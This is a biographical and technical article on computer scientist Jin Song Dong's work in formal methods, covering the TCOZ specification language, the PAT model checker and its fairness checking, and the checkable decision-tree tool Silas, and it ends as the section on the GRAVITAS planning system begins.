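# Jin Song Dong: Career and Work in Formal Methods

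## Education, CSIRO and the first years in Singapore, 1989 to 2005

Jin Song Dong is a professor of computer science at the National University of Singapore (NUS). He works on formal methods, the use of mathematics to describe systems exactly and check that they behave as intended.

### Formal methods at a level crossing

Testing means running a program on some inputs and comparing the results with what the programmer wanted, so it covers only the cases somebody thought to try. Formal methods involve describing the system mathematically and reasoning about everything that description allows.

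*Timed Patterns* (Dong, Hao and colleagues, 2004) works through the example of a level crossing in full. A train signals a controller at least 3 time units before it enters the crossing and stays there for at most 2. Exactly 1 unit after the signal arrives, the controller orders the gate to close, which takes less than 1 unit. The train signals again when it leaves. Within 1 unit, the controller orders the gate to rise, which takes between 1 and 2 units.

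Those rules, written in a language with exact mathematical meaning, are a formal specification. The same language can express the crossing's purpose, which is to keep the gate down whenever a train is on the crossing.

Model checking tests that requirement automatically by exploring the states that the crossing can reach. One state might be "train approaching, gate coming down, 0.6 units since the order". Time is continuous, so there are infinitely many states, and a checker for timed systems groups those that differ only in clock readings that don't affect what can happen next. If the checker reaches a state with a train on the crossing and the gate still up, it reports the steps that led there.

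A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver looks for values that make a set of formulas true. Suppose that, on a clock started when the train signals, the train enters at time *e* and the gate is fully down at time *g*. The rules give *e* ≥ 3. They also give *g* < 2, because the gate waits 1 unit for its order and then needs less than 1 more to close. An accident requires *e* < *g*, and the solver finds no values that satisfy all three conditions. If the gate could take almost 3 units to close, *g* could be anything under 4, and the solver would return a specific accident, such as *e* = 3 and *g* = 3.5.

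Both techniques check only the description. A real gate with a rusted hinge can still break the one-unit rule, and the proof then doesn't guarantee anyone's safety. The description therefore matters a great deal, and Dong spent most of his first decade of research on languages for writing such descriptions.

### Queensland and CSIRO

Dong studied at the University of Queensland in Brisbane from 1989 to 1992 and earned a Bachelor of Information Technology with first-class honours, majoring in software engineering. According to the CV on his National University of Singapore homepage, he worked as a research assistant in Queensland's computer science department over the summer of 1991–92 and tutored there from 1991 to 1995. He was a senior research assistant at the Software Verification Research Centre from November 1992 to January 1993, and held an Australian Postgraduate Award from 1993 to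 1995.

His doctoral thesis, dated October 1995, is titled *Formal Object Modelling Techniques and Denotational Semantics Studies*. Formal object modelling describes a system as a collection of objects, each with its own data and operations, in a notation with exact meaning. Denotational semantics assigns a mathematical object to every construct of a programming language, which makes it possible to prove that two programs do the same thing. Dong and his co-authors combined the two in papers of 1994 and 1997, using object-oriented specification to define the meaning of programming languages.

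Dong's CV does not name his thesis supervisor. Of the nine papers it lists from 1993 to 1997, Roger Duke co-wrote eight and Gordon Rose three, so the supervisor was probably Duke, though co-authorship does not prove it. Dong and Duke continued to work together after the degree. *Knowledge, State, Event and Time in System Modeling* (2008), a textbook they wrote with colleagues, grew out of research at both universities.

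Object-oriented specification was something of a local speciality. Graeme Smith wrote his doctoral thesis, *An Object-Oriented Approach to Formal Specification* (1992), in the same department, and in 1995 Duke, Rose and Smith published an article advocating the language Object-Z for describing technical standards. Dong's own papers from this period deal with what it means for one object to contain another, or to have exclusive control of it.

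In 1995 Dong won the Richard Jago Memorial Prize, which the University of Queensland's *Prize Register* (2026) lists. The same year he joined CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, as a research scientist in its Division of Mathematical and Information Sciences. He became a senior research scientist in 1998 and moved to NUS as an assistant professor later that year.

The main product of Dong's CSIRO years was Timed Communicating Object Z (TCOZ), a specification language he designed with Brendan Mahony of the Defence Science and Technology Organisation, the Australian government's defence research agency. The two agencies' joint fellowship programme supported the work in 1997 and 1998, according to *The TCOZ Home Page* of the National University of Singapore (NUS), and an NUS grant supported it from 1999 to 2002.

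### TCOZ: data and timing in one language

Mahony and Dong introduced the language in *Blending Object-Z and Timed CSP* (1998), presented at the International Conference on Software Engineering in Kyoto. Their fuller account, *Timed Communicating Object Z* (February 2000), explained the language's syntax and semantics and used it to specify a building's system of several lifts. They argued that existing notations were good either at data and calculation or at concurrent processes that react to events, while a real-time system needs both.

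They made their argument using a small component called a timed collection. It stores items as they arrive and returns the oldest one on request. Every item has a time limit, and if nobody takes it by then, the component must discard it and never return it. Adding, returning and discarding an item each take a short, fixed time.

Object-Z describes the stored items well. An Object-Z specification consists of classes, and each class lists the data an object holds, a condition the data must always satisfy, and the operations. Each operation is a relation between the state before and the state after. *Add*, for instance, relates a collection to the same collection with one more item. But standard Object-Z treats an operation as instantaneous and has no conventions for time. To express the shelf life, the specifier has to add a clock to the object's data and a dummy operation, *Wait*, whose only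 purpose is to let time pass when nothing else is happening.

The order of events causes more trouble. In Object-Z an operation can happen exactly when its precondition holds, that is, when the current state permits some legal result. The specifier therefore controls the order of operations through their preconditions, and so loses a convenience of Z, the parent language, in which a designer may always replace an operation with one that works in more situations. In Object-Z, replacing *Purge* this way may make the component discard fresh items, because a weaker precondition also lets the operation happen more often.

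Timed CSP has the opposite strengths. It extends Communicating Sequential Processes (CSP), Tony Hoare's notation for systems whose parts run at once and interact through shared events. An event happens only when the process and its surroundings are both ready for it. The timed version adds a delay and a timeout. The timeout reads

(*a* → *P*) ▷{*t*} *Q*

and means: offer event *a*, and if it occurs carry on as *P*, but if it has not occurred by time *t*, do *Q* instead. The shelf life needs nothing more than this. CSP has no real notion of stored data, however, so the specifier must carry the whole collection along as a parameter of the process and rewrite it by hand at every step. Mahony and Dong found the result unwieldy even for a toy example.

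Their way of joining the two was to treat an Object-Z operation as a CSP process, one that makes some changes to the data and then stops. Once that holds, an operation can appear anywhere a process can: after an event, inside a timeout, in parallel with another operation. A class whose objects act on their own initiative gets a process called *Main*, which runs for as long as the object exists. Such objects hide their data from one another and communicate only over channels. For a collection with something in it, the heart of *Main* is

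(*Add* □ *Delete*) ▷{*t*} *Purge*

where the box means that the surroundings choose, and *t* is the time left before the oldest item goes stale. After any of the three, the process starts again.

Suppose the shelf life is 5 seconds, and ignore the short time each operation takes. An item arrives at second 0, so *t* is 5. When another item arrives at second 3, *Add* stores it and the loop restarts, with 2 seconds left for the older item. If a request comes at second 4, *Delete* hands over the older item. If no request or new item comes by second 5, the timeout passes control to *Purge*. The line above specifies this behaviour without a clock variable or a *Wait* operation, and the definitions of *Add*, *Delete* and *Purge* remain ordinary Object-Z.

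TCOZ also separates guards from preconditions, which Object-Z had combined. A guard determines whether a process may start, so it can block a request for an item from an empty collection. A precondition specifies the states in which an operation has a defined result. If the operation starts in any other state, it may do anything. Because guards handle sequencing, designers could again widen preconditions, as they do in Z.

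One drawback of the blend was that operations running in parallel on the same data could interfere. Mahony and Dong gave the example of one operation that replaces *x* with its square root while another replaces it with its half. Both give 2 when *x* = 4, but when *x* = 16 one gives 4 and the other 8, and the system deadlocks. When *x* = 2 there is no whole-number root, and the behaviour is undefined. They advised using such combinations sparingly, and preferably on operations that touch different data.

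Clemens Fischer and Graeme Smith had also each independently proposed combining Object-Z and CSP, but without timing, and both treated a whole operation as a single instantaneous event. TCOZ allowed an operation to consist of many small updates, which was the better choice for a language about deadlines because its users could specify how long an operation takes and let other things happen meanwhile.

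### Getting a machine to check the models

TCOZ specifications were precise, but in the language's first years no tool could check them for timing errors. Dong and colleagues translated TCOZ into timed automata, a simpler formalism that already had good checkers, rather than build a checker from scratch. One co-author, Wang Yi of Uppsala University, had helped create one of those checkers, UPPAAL.

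A timed automaton is a diagram of states and transitions with a few clocks attached. A transition can require that a clock has reached some value, and it can reset clocks to zero. A state can limit how long the system may stay in it. These features are low-level, and designers normally have to work out the clock conditions by hand.

The translation supplies a ready-made pattern for each timing construct in TCOZ. Take the gate from the level crossing. Its opening behaviour in TCOZ is

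*Open* = *up* → (*Raise* • WaitUntil 1; *Up*) • Deadline 2

which means that after the order *up* the gate starts to rise, takes at least 1 time unit over it, and is open within 2. For "Deadline 2" the translation introduces a clock, sets it to zero at the start, and adds the condition "clock at most 2" to every state inside. For "WaitUntil 1" it puts the condition "clock at least 1" on the way out. Patterns nest, so a task that repeats at a fixed period is a deadline inside a wait inside a loop. The gate as a whole becomes an automaton with four states: up, coming down, down and going up.

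To show that the translation preserves behaviour, Dong and colleagues proved that each TCOZ process and its automaton can match each other step for step, in both visible events and the passage of time. They also wrote a Java program that does the translation and produces files UPPAAL can read.

They then used UPPAAL to check two properties of the complete crossing, with the train, controller and gate modelled as three automata. The first, for safety, was that the gate is down whenever the train is in. The second, for motorists' convenience, was that the gate never stays closed for more than 10 time units at a stretch. UPPAAL verified both.

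The crossing example suits this translation because its operations do little more than change a status label. The translation turns each operation into a single state, so the checker can analyse the order and timing of operations but very little of the calculation inside them. For a component like the timed collection, whose contents matter, this omits much of what Object-Z was used to describe. Using another group's checker was a sensible first step, and Dong later co-founded one, the Process Analysis Toolkit (PAT).

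### Checking web ontologies

Between 2002 and 2004 Dong applied the same approach, translating a description into a language that already has tools, to ontologies for the semantic web. The semantic web was a project to publish data on the web in a form that programs could interpret. It relied on ontologies, machine-readable vocabularies that define classes of things and the relations between them. An ontology can contradict itself, for example by declaring that every student is a person and that no person is a machine, but then classifying a robot as a student. No program can draw sensible conclusions from such an ontology.

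Dong, Sun Jing and Wang Hai presented a method for checking such documents with Alloy at the Formal Methods Europe symposium in 2003. Alloy is a specification language whose analyser automatically searches all cases up to a chosen size for one that breaks a stated rule. At the International Conference on Software Engineering in 2004, Dong and three co-authors did the same for DAML+OIL, an early ontology language, with Z/EVES, a theorem prover for Z. Unlike Alloy's search, a proof in Z/EVES holds for cases of every size, but it usually needs a person to guide it. A third paper, at the World Wide Web Conference in New York the same year, proposed a combined approach. Wang co-wrote all three papers and completed a doctorate on the subject under Dong's supervision with the thesis *Semantic Web and Formal Design Methods* (2004).

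Dong co-chaired the programmes of two conferences in Singapore, the Asia-Pacific Software Engineering Conference in 2000 and the International Conference on Formal Engineering Methods (ICFEM) in 2003. NUS gave him its Young Researcher Award in 2004 and made him an associate professor in 2005.

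## The PAT model checker, its research group and Dong's students, 2005 to 2015

After his promotion in 2005, Dong also served as assistant dean in the graduate office of NUS's School of Computing until 2008. Kellogg College, Oxford, elected him a visiting fellow during his 2006 sabbatical. In 2007 he began building a model checker, the Process Analysis Toolkit (PAT), with Sun Jun, who had recently completed a doctorate under him, and Liu Yang, who was still a doctoral student.

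The group could already translate TCOZ for the checker UPPAAL, but the translation lost much of what TCOZ could express. In slides from 2012, Liu gave further reasons for building a new tool. Existing checkers took a long time to learn. SPIN, one of the best known, made it difficult to describe several processes synchronising on one event, which is basic to CSP. Extending somebody else's checker meant working through complicated code. A new checker needed a parser, a simulator, search algorithms and a display for counterexamples, so the group designed PAT as a framework that let later projects reuse those parts.

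### From a model to a counterexample

A PAT user writes a model and an assertion about it. The modelling language is CSP with features from ordinary programming languages, such as shared variables, arrays, loops and if-then-else. The assertion might be that the system never deadlocks, or that it satisfies a formula of linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always" and "eventually". PAT explores the reachable states and either confirms the assertion or returns a counterexample, a sequence of events that violates it.

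Take two philosophers at a table with two forks. Each needs both forks to eat. In CSP notation their behaviour is

*Phil0* = *take.0.0* → *take.0.1* → *put.0* → *Phil0*

*Phil1* = *take.1.1* → *take.1.0* → *put.1* → *Phil1*

where *take.1.0* means that philosopher 1 takes fork 0, and *put.1* means that philosopher 1 returns both forks. The model also needs a process for each fork, so that only one philosopher can hold it at a time.

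The system has six reachable states. Both forks may be free, either philosopher may hold one fork or two, or each may hold one. From that last state nothing can happen, because each philosopher is waiting for the fork in the other's hand. If the user has asserted that the system never deadlocks, PAT returns the trace

⟨*take.0.0*, *take.1.1*⟩

One fix is to make both philosophers reach for fork 0 first. Whoever gets it can then always get fork 1 as well. Five states remain, each with at least one possible next step, and PAT confirms the assertion.

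PAT can quickly check larger versions of the dining philosophers problem when a counterexample is easy to reach. In a December 2008 technical report, *Towards a Toolkit for Flexible and Efficient Verification under Fairness*, Sun, Liu and colleagues ran a version with 15 philosophers, and PAT took 0.1 seconds to show that a given philosopher might never eat again.

### Fairness

The repaired table cannot deadlock, but philosopher 0 could still keep picking up and putting down both forks for ever while philosopher 1 starves. The requirement that philosopher 1 always eats again is a liveness property, which means that something good must eventually happen. A counterexample is usually a loop in which the good thing never happens. Some of these loops are real faults, but others could occur only if the scheduler ignored one process for ever. Designers exclude these unrealistic loops with a fairness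 assumption.

Sun, Liu and colleagues, in *PAT*, presented at the Computer Aided Verification conference (CAV) in 2009, worked with three such assumptions:

- **Weak fairness:** if an action is possible continuously from some point on, it occurs infinitely often.
- **Strong local fairness:** if an action is possible infinitely often, even with interruptions, it occurs infinitely often.
- **Strong global fairness:** if the system returns to a state infinitely often, it takes every step out of that state infinitely often.

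Weak fairness does not prevent philosopher 1 from starving, because fork 0 is repeatedly in use and the philosopher is never continuously able to take it. Strong local fairness does, because the fork becomes free again in every round. Strong global fairness matters when one action can have several results, as with tossing a coin. Strong local fairness requires only that the tossing continue, so it allows an endless run of heads, but strong global fairness requires tails to come up infinitely often too.

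Strong global fairness, the strongest assumption, had practical uses. Population protocols are rules for networks of very simple devices, such as sensors, that interact in pairs. Michael Fischer and Hong Jiang proved in 2006 that identical devices in a ring cannot reliably elect a leader from every starting state under strong local fairness alone. Their protocol for rings needed strong global fairness, which, as far as Sun and his co-authors knew, no tool could check.

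A user of an existing checker could write the fairness assumptions into the property, in the form "if the scheduler is fair, a leader emerges". The checker then had to turn the whole formula into an automaton, whose size can grow exponentially with the size of the formula. In a test by Sun and colleagues, SPIN took 0.19 seconds to build the automaton for two simple fairness conditions, 4.44 seconds for three and 128 seconds for four. With five, it had not finished after an hour.

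PAT leaves the property alone and looks for fair loops directly. It finds a strongly connected component, a set of states that can all reach one another, within the behaviour that violates the property. It then tests the component against the chosen assumption:

- Under weak fairness, PAT discards the component if some action is possible in all its states but never occurs inside it.
- Under strong local fairness, PAT removes the states where a neglected action is possible and searches the remainder for smaller components.
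- Under strong global fairness, PAT discards any component with a step leading out, since a run that stayed inside would neglect that step for ever.

At the repaired table, the loop that starves philosopher 1 has three states: both forks free, philosopher 0 holding one, and philosopher 0 holding both. Philosopher 1 could take fork 0 when both are free, but never does within the loop. Under strong local fairness, PAT removes the state in which both forks are free. The other two states no longer form a loop, so the counterexample disappears. Under weak fairness, the loop remains and PAT reports it as a counterexample.

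The CAV paper compared PAT with SPIN on several protocols. These are some of the times, in seconds:

| Protocol | Devices | PAT, weak fairness | SPIN, weak fairness | PAT, strong global fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader election, every pair connected | 5 | 4.7 | 35.7 | 4.1 |
| Leader election, every pair connected | 8 | 726.6 | 5,720 | 673.1 |
| Leader election, ring | 5 | 0.8 | under 0.1 | 299.0 |
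| Token passing, ring | 9 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 640.2 |

PAT was roughly eight times faster than SPIN on the fully connected networks, partly because of how the test was set up. SPIN applied weak fairness to whole processes, not single actions, so the group rewrote every action as a separate SPIN process. Sun and colleagues acknowledged that this slowed SPIN down, by a factor that grew with the size of a fully connected network. SPIN was faster on the two rings, where weak fairness is not enough and the task was to find a counterexample. The last column is more important, because SPIN could handle strong global fairness only if it was written into the property being checked, which was infeasible even for three devices.

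### A fault in a published election protocol

The new algorithm soon exposed an error in a leader election protocol from Jiang's doctoral thesis at Yale (2007). The protocol is meant to ensure that a ring with an odd number of devices eventually settles on exactly one leader from any starting state, even a corrupted one.

Each device has a label, 0 or 1. In an odd ring the labels cannot alternate around the whole ring, so somewhere two neighbours have the same label, and that place is called a barrier. Barriers move clockwise and send probes to detect a leader. A leader is supposed to absorb any probe that reaches it, while a probe that gets all the way round creates a new leader. Leaders also fire "bullets" anticlockwise, which remove any other leader they hit unless a barrier absorbs the bullet first.

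PAT found a run on a ring of three devices that ends in an endless loop with leaders at devices 0 and 1. A probe is stuck at device 0 because it cannot pass the leader at device 1, and the thesis's pseudocode omitted the instruction for that leader to absorb it. While the probe stays there, the barrier between devices 2 and 0 cannot move. Device 1 keeps firing bullets at device 0, but the barrier absorbs each one before it can remove the leader there. The run takes every step available in the loop infinitely often, so even strong global fairness does not exclude it.

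Jiang confirmed the counterexample, which simulations had missed. The thesis's prose had included the rule about absorbing probes, so the fault lay only in the pseudocode. PAT found no counterexample in a revised version. Sun and colleagues noted that the group had translated the protocol without knowing how it worked and had found the counterexample within seconds. In *Verification of Population Ring Protocols in PAT*, Liu, Pang and colleagues described the same fault and their checks of other ring protocols, including one that colours devices so that each can tell its neighbours apart.

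### Too many states

The main limit on PAT, as on every model checker, is that the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components. The election protocol has five bits per device, so a ring of *N* devices has 2^(5*N*) starting configurations, which is 32,768 for three devices and more than 33 million for five. Under strong global fairness, PAT finished the check for three devices in 11.8 seconds but did not finish it for five.

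The group addressed the problem in several ways. Partial order reduction applies when actions do not affect one another. Ten such actions can occur in more than 3.6 million orders, but if the order makes no difference to the property being checked, the checker needs to follow only one. Process counter abstraction applies when processes are identical, and records only how many are in each state, not which ones. Ten processes with three states each have 59,049 combinations of states but only 66 different sets of counts.

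Partial order reduction conflicts with strong fairness because it may remove steps that fairness requires. PAT therefore switches it off when the user applies strong fairness to a whole system. Users can instead attach fairness assumptions only to the actions that need them, and PAT can still reduce the rest. On one scheduling benchmark, Sun and colleagues took 132.2 seconds to check 12 processes with strong local fairness applied throughout. With fairness attached to selected actions, they checked 200 processes in 27.4 seconds.

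These two techniques work only when a model has the right structure. Neither helps much when the model's processes all differ and constantly interfere with one another.

### Time, probability and new kinds of system

PAT at first checked systems in which only the order of events matters. From 2009 the group added Stateful Timed CSP, a language with built-in deadlines and timeouts, much as in TCOZ. PAT supplies the clocks itself, so the group no longer needed to translate such models for UPPAAL.

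The group next added probability to PAT, in papers from 2010 to 2012. It used Markov decision processes, which describe choices whose outcomes have known probabilities. Suppose each attempt to send a message fails with probability 0.1, and the model leaves open whether the sender stops after one attempt or makes up to three. The chance of delivery then lies between 0.9 and 0.999, and PAT calculates both limits. Dong later used PAT in this way to analyse tennis matches.

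Liu worked on the correctness of data structures that several threads share. A shared queue is linearizable if every operation can be understood as happening at a single instant between its call and its return. For example, if one thread has finished adding an item to an empty queue before another thread asks for one, the second thread must not find the queue empty. PAT tests for linearizability by comparing a model of the real code with a model of an ideal queue whose operations are instantaneous. The code passes if every sequence of calls and returns it can produce is also possible for the ideal queue.

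By 2012, according to Liu, PAT had more than ten modules for different kinds of system, including web services, security protocols and sensor networks. The sensor module revealed a bug in Trickle, an algorithm for spreading new code through a network while keeping traffic low. About 30 people were working on PAT at NUS and the Singapore University of Technology and Design, half of them doctoral students. Dong, Sun and Liu taught tutorials called "Build Your Own Model Checker in One Month" at conferences in 2011 and 2013.

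### Sun Jun, Liu Yang and the other students

Sun had worked with Dong on deriving designs automatically from example scenarios before they started PAT. He was first author of the CAV paper and of the main papers on Stateful Timed CSP. Liu was first author of the papers on linearizability, on running PAT across several processor cores, and on the architecture that allowed new modules to be added. Author order is only a rough guide to who did what, but it suggests that Sun led the work on languages and fairness, and Liu the work on the framework and concurrent data structures.

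Sun and Liu both stayed in Singapore. Sun joined Singapore Management University in 2019 and has been a full professor there since January 2022, according to the university's *SUN Jun*. He also co-directs its research centre for intelligent software engineering. Liu left NUS for Nanyang Technological University in 2012, according to the university's *Liu Yang*. He is now a full professor and executive director of its Cyber Security Research Centre, according to the university's *Our People*, and has held the President's Chair since 2024.

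Other former doctoral students became academics. Their positions below come from Dong's National University of Singapore homepage, which does not show when he last checked them. Family names come first.

| Student | Doctorate | Post | Work with Dong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun Jing | 2003 | Associate professor, University of Auckland | A web format for Z specifications |
| Wang Hai | 2004 | Lecturer, Aston University | Checking web ontologies |
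| Li Yuan-Fang | 2006 | Associate professor, Monash University | Proofs about web ontologies |
| Yuan Ling | 2008 | Professor, Huazhong University of Science and Technology | Fault-tolerant software designs |
| Liu Shuang | 2015 | Associate professor, Tianjin University | Formal meaning for design diagrams |
| Bai Guangdong | 2015 | Associate professor, University of Queensland | Security of web logins and Android apps |

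Many others went into industry, at companies including Google, Apple and United Overseas Bank. Dong's homepage names 25 doctoral graduates, the latest from 2021, although its biography gives a total of 33. His 2026 NUS Computing staff page, *DONG Jin Song*, gives a total of 34.

### Adoption, awards and service

PAT had more than 1,900 registered users from over 400 organisations by 2012, according to Liu. NUS Computing (2019) reported more than 4,300 users from over 1,000 organisations by May 2019, including Hewlett-Packard, Intel, Toyota, Microsoft and Huawei. By then, more than 100 publications and 12 doctoral theses had described the system. The user figures count registrations, so they do not show how many people used PAT regularly or what the companies did with it.

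In November 2018 Dong, Sun and Liu received the Most Influential System Award at the 20th International Conference on Formal Engineering Methods (ICFEM), on Australia's Gold Coast. It was one of four awards the conference gave for its anniversary. Dong sits on ICFEM's steering committee, co-chaired its programme for a second time in 2010, and was general co-chair of the 2013 conference in Queenstown, New Zealand.

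His work also won best-paper awards at the International Conference on Engineering of Complex Computer Systems (ICECCS) in 2012 and 2015, and one from the journal *Software and Systems Modeling* in 2014. The staff page doesn't name the papers. The journal award was probably for an article about checking software architectures with random behaviour, the only article from that journal in Dong's publication list for 2014.

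In 2007 Dong co-chaired the Integrated Formal Methods conference in Oxford and the ICECCS programme in Auckland. In 2010 he was general chair of two conferences in Singapore, one on automated verification and one on secure software. In 2013 he was general co-chair of ICECCS, also held in Singapore.

The largest of these jobs was FM 2014, the 19th symposium of Formal Methods Europe and the first in Asia. NUS hosted it from 12 to 16 May 2014. Dong was general chair, Liu ran the local arrangements, and Sun co-chaired the programme with Cliff Jones of Newcastle University and Pekka Pihlajasaari of the company Data Abstraction, as Formal Methods Europe's *FM 2014 Preliminary Call* (2012) announced. The programme included 45 papers chosen from 150 submissions, according to the proceedings, *FM 2014*, edited by Jones, Pihlajasaari and Sun (2014).

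Three Singapore universities organised the symposium with the Image and Pervasive Access Lab (IPAL), according to the programme book of FM 2014 (2014). IPAL was a joint French and Singaporean laboratory whose partners included NUS, the French research agency CNRS and Singapore's Institute for Infocomm Research. The lab worked on information technology for health and wellbeing, according to IPAL's *Inclusive Smart Cities and Digital Health* (2016). Dong was its co-director for NUS from 2013 to 2019. He co-wrote a 2014 paper with its French director, Mounir Mokhtari, on checking pervasive computing systems, in which sensors and computers are built into everyday surroundings.

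Dong also sits on the steering committees of the Asia-Pacific Software Engineering Conference and the Pacific Rim International Symposium on Dependable Computing, and on the advisory board of Formal Methods Europe. He served on the editorial board of *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology* from 2015 to 2020, and has served on the editorial boards of *Formal Aspects of Computing* and *Innovations in Systems and Software Engineering*, a NASA journal.

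## Full professor, the Griffith affiliation and checkable machine learning, 2016 to 2022

NUS promoted Dong to full professor in 2016. According to his NUS homepage, he has sat on the university's Senate since 2020 and on the School of Computing's promotion committee since 2021. In 2022 he returned to the school's graduate office for a second term as assistant dean.

Until then Dong had mostly checked systems whose behaviour people had specified, such as protocols, gates and shared queues. He and a group of colleagues in Brisbane now began working on machine-learning models, which learn their rules from data, and autonomous vehicles that have to make new plans far from any operator.

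### Griffith University and the Brisbane group

Most of the group worked at Griffith University. Zhé Hóu and Hadrien Bride specialised in automated reasoning, and Hóu later worked with Dong on language models. Seyedali Mirjalili worked on optimisation algorithms that imitate nature. *Nature-Inspired Optimizers* (Mirjalili, Dong and Lewis, 2019) collects tutorials on such algorithms, including one based on ant colonies. *Multi-Objective Optimization using Artificial Intelligence Techniques* (Mirjalili and Dong, 2020) covers problems with several objectives, such as making a part both light and strong.

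Dong had a Griffith affiliation alongside his post at NUS. Two short papers in Sun and Sun's *Formal Methods and Software Engineering* (2018), the proceedings of ICFEM 2018, list him under both NUS and Griffith's Institute for Integrated and Intelligent Systems. Lin, Hou and Mahony's *Formal Methods and Software Engineering* (2020), the proceedings of ICFEM 2020, also lists him under both universities.

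Other documents list only NUS as Dong's affiliation, including the programme committee list in the same 2018 proceedings, a 2019 paper on the machine-learning tool Silas, and the programme of a Sydney safety conference, aSCSa's *ASSC 2017* (2017). His CV omits Griffith, and the National University of Singapore's *Jin Song Dong* lists joint appointments only within NUS. None of these documents gives his title at Griffith or the dates of the affiliation. Tony Hoare, a keynote speaker at ICFEM 2018, listed the same Griffith institute third, after Cambridge and Microsoft Research, so an affiliation with it evidently did not require a full-time job in Brisbane.

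The institute organised and sponsored ICFEM 2018 on the Gold Coast, where PAT won its award. Dong served on the programme committee. The proceedings list no general chair.

Dong was general co-chair of ICFEM 2020 with Jim McCarthy of Australia's Defence Science and Technology. NUS hosted the conference, which the pandemic delayed from October 2020 to March 2021. The organisers included collaborators from each stage of Dong's career. Brendan Mahony, who had worked with him on TCOZ, co-chaired the programme with Hóu and Shang-Wei Lin. Sun Jun and Liu Yang managed the finances, and Bride chaired the workshops.

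### Silas: checking a model one tree at a time

Dong co-founded Dependable Intelligence, a Brisbane company that distributes the machine learning tool Silas. Silas learns from tables of past cases, such as loan applications, and predicts a yes-or-no outcome for new ones. In *Silas*, Bride, Hóu and colleagues (2019) set out to make the tool's models checkable by logic.

They chose decision trees over neural networks because a tree already consists of logical conditions. Each internal node tests a condition on the case, and the results determine which leaf the case reaches. The tree predicts the outcome that was more common among the training cases that reached the same leaf. In Silas, a condition can be any formula built from arithmetic, comparisons and logical connectives, such as "debt is less than 0.4 times income".

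A single large tree tends to fit the accidents of its training data, so Silas grows hundreds, each from a different random sample, and combines their predictions. Here is a model with just three trees, with income and debt in thousands of dollars:

| Tree | Approves a loan when |
|---|---|
| A | Income is at least 30 |
| B | Income is at least 25 and debt is below 10 |
| C | Income is at least 20 and the applicant has had the same job for 2 years |

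Suppose the bank's rule is that nobody with an income below 20 may get a loan. To check tree A, Silas turns its two branches into a formula:

(income ≥ 30 ∧ approve) ∨ (income < 30 ∧ refuse)

It then adds the opposite of the rule, "approve ∧ income < 20", and passes everything to Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 finds no income that satisfies both parts, because tree A approves only incomes of at least 30. Tree A therefore obeys the rule, and trees B and C pass in the same way.

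The whole model therefore obeys the rule. If the trees decide by majority, at least two must approve an applicant, and each tree approves only applicants with an income of at least 20.

Silas takes a weighted average of the proportion of approvals in the leaf each tree reaches, rather than counting votes. The model can still approve only if at least one tree leans towards approval, because if every tree leaned towards refusal, their weighted average would too.

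If tree C instead approves anyone who has had the same job for 5 years, Z3 finds a violation, such as an applicant with an income of 15 and 6 years in the job. But trees A and B refuse everyone with an income below 25, so the majority vote still denies this applicant a loan, and the model as a whole satisfies the rule even though tree C doesn't.

When the model averages proportions, its answer depends on the size of each tree's proportion. If the new tree C reaches a leaf where every past applicant got a loan, and A and B reach leaves where 45% did, the plain average is about 63% and the model approves. A failed check on one tree is therefore a reason for the bank to investigate further, but it does not show that the model is faulty.

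Bride and colleagues accepted this limitation to make checking faster. An earlier method by John Törnblom and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani gives a definite answer either way, but it has to check the combinations of leaves that the trees can reach together. Three trees with four leaves each have up to 64 combinations, while Silas checks 12 leaves. Bride and colleagues said the earlier method was practical for up to 25 trees of depth 20. In their test on used-car auction data, Silas checked 1,000 trees with a maximum depth of 32 in under 20 minutes. The time grew in proportion to the number of trees but exponentially with their depth.

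The shortcut is valid only when there are two possible outcomes. Suppose a model can output approval, refusal or referral to a manager. One tree gives 55% to approval and 45% to referral, and another gives 55% to refusal and 45% to referral. Averaging them gives 45% to referral and 27.5% to each of the others, so the combined model outputs referral although neither tree does. A rule about referrals could therefore fail in the combined model even though each tree satisfies it.

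When a model fails the check, the user can have Silas train a new one that is guaranteed to comply. Silas first removes the training cases that break the rule, then builds the rule into every tree. In the used-car example, the rule was never to recommend a car from a range that its maker had recalled. The guarantee covers only the rule, so a model could satisfy the bank's rule and still make bad decisions, such as refusing every loan.

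Silas also uses the solver to explain models. It collects the branches that lead to one outcome and looks for the largest set of conditions that can all be true together. Bride, Dong and their co-authors applied this method to a public diabetes data set in a short paper in the proceedings edited by Sun and Sun. They found that an age of 30 to 34 and one or two pregnancies were among the main indicators of a positive result, but warned that the data covered only 768 patients. Doctors could compare these conditions with what they know, but the conditions describe how the model decides, not what causes diabetes.

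### Speed and accuracy in 2019

Bride and colleagues compared Silas with H2O and Ranger, two widely used programs for building random forests, the many-tree models described above. They ran all three on a desktop computer with 32 gigabytes of memory. The table gives their results on flight records. The accuracy score, ROC-AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

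| Flight records | Program | Time (seconds) | Peak memory (GB) | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Silas | 16.8 | 0.6 | 0.752 |
| 1 million | H2O | 61.2 | 5.1 | 0.744 |
| 1 million | Ranger | 62.9 | 3.1 | 0.722 |
| 10 million | Silas | 195.7 | 4.3 | 0.793 |
| 10 million | H2O | 1,216 | 12.6 | 0.772 |
| 10 million | Ranger | 1,195.9 | 30 | 0.741 |

Silas was about six times faster than either rival on the larger set. Much of this speed came from two complete rewrites of its code, which cut the time on 10 million records from 804 seconds to 196 and the memory from 25.9 gigabytes to 4.3. The rewrites slightly reduced accuracy from the original version's 0.802.

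The results on three other data sets were closer. Silas and Ranger both beat H2O on the used-car data. On credit card records and particle physics data, H2O scored slightly higher than Silas under some settings. Bride and colleagues attributed this to Silas trying a fixed set of cut-off points when it splits a numerical feature, whereas H2O adapts its cut-off points to the data.

The comparison showed that checkable trees can be at least as fast and accurate as ordinary random forests. It did not include neural networks or boosting programs such as XGBoost, which build many small trees in sequence to correct earlier mistakes.

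A journal article on Silas followed in 2021 in *Expert Systems with Applications*. The National University of Singapore's *Citation for Professor Dong Jin Song*, written for his 2020 research award, reports thousands of Silas downloads. The 2026 NUS Computing staff page lists more than 50,000.

### GRAVITAS: a plan as a path through a model

Dong, Bride and Hóu also worked with Mahony and Martin Oxenham of Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group on planning for underwater vehicles. They introduced their system, GRAVITAS (Goal Reasoning And Verification for Independent Trusted Autonomous Systems), in a short paper at ICFEM 2018, and a journal article followed in *Engineering Applications of Artificial Intelligence* in 2021.

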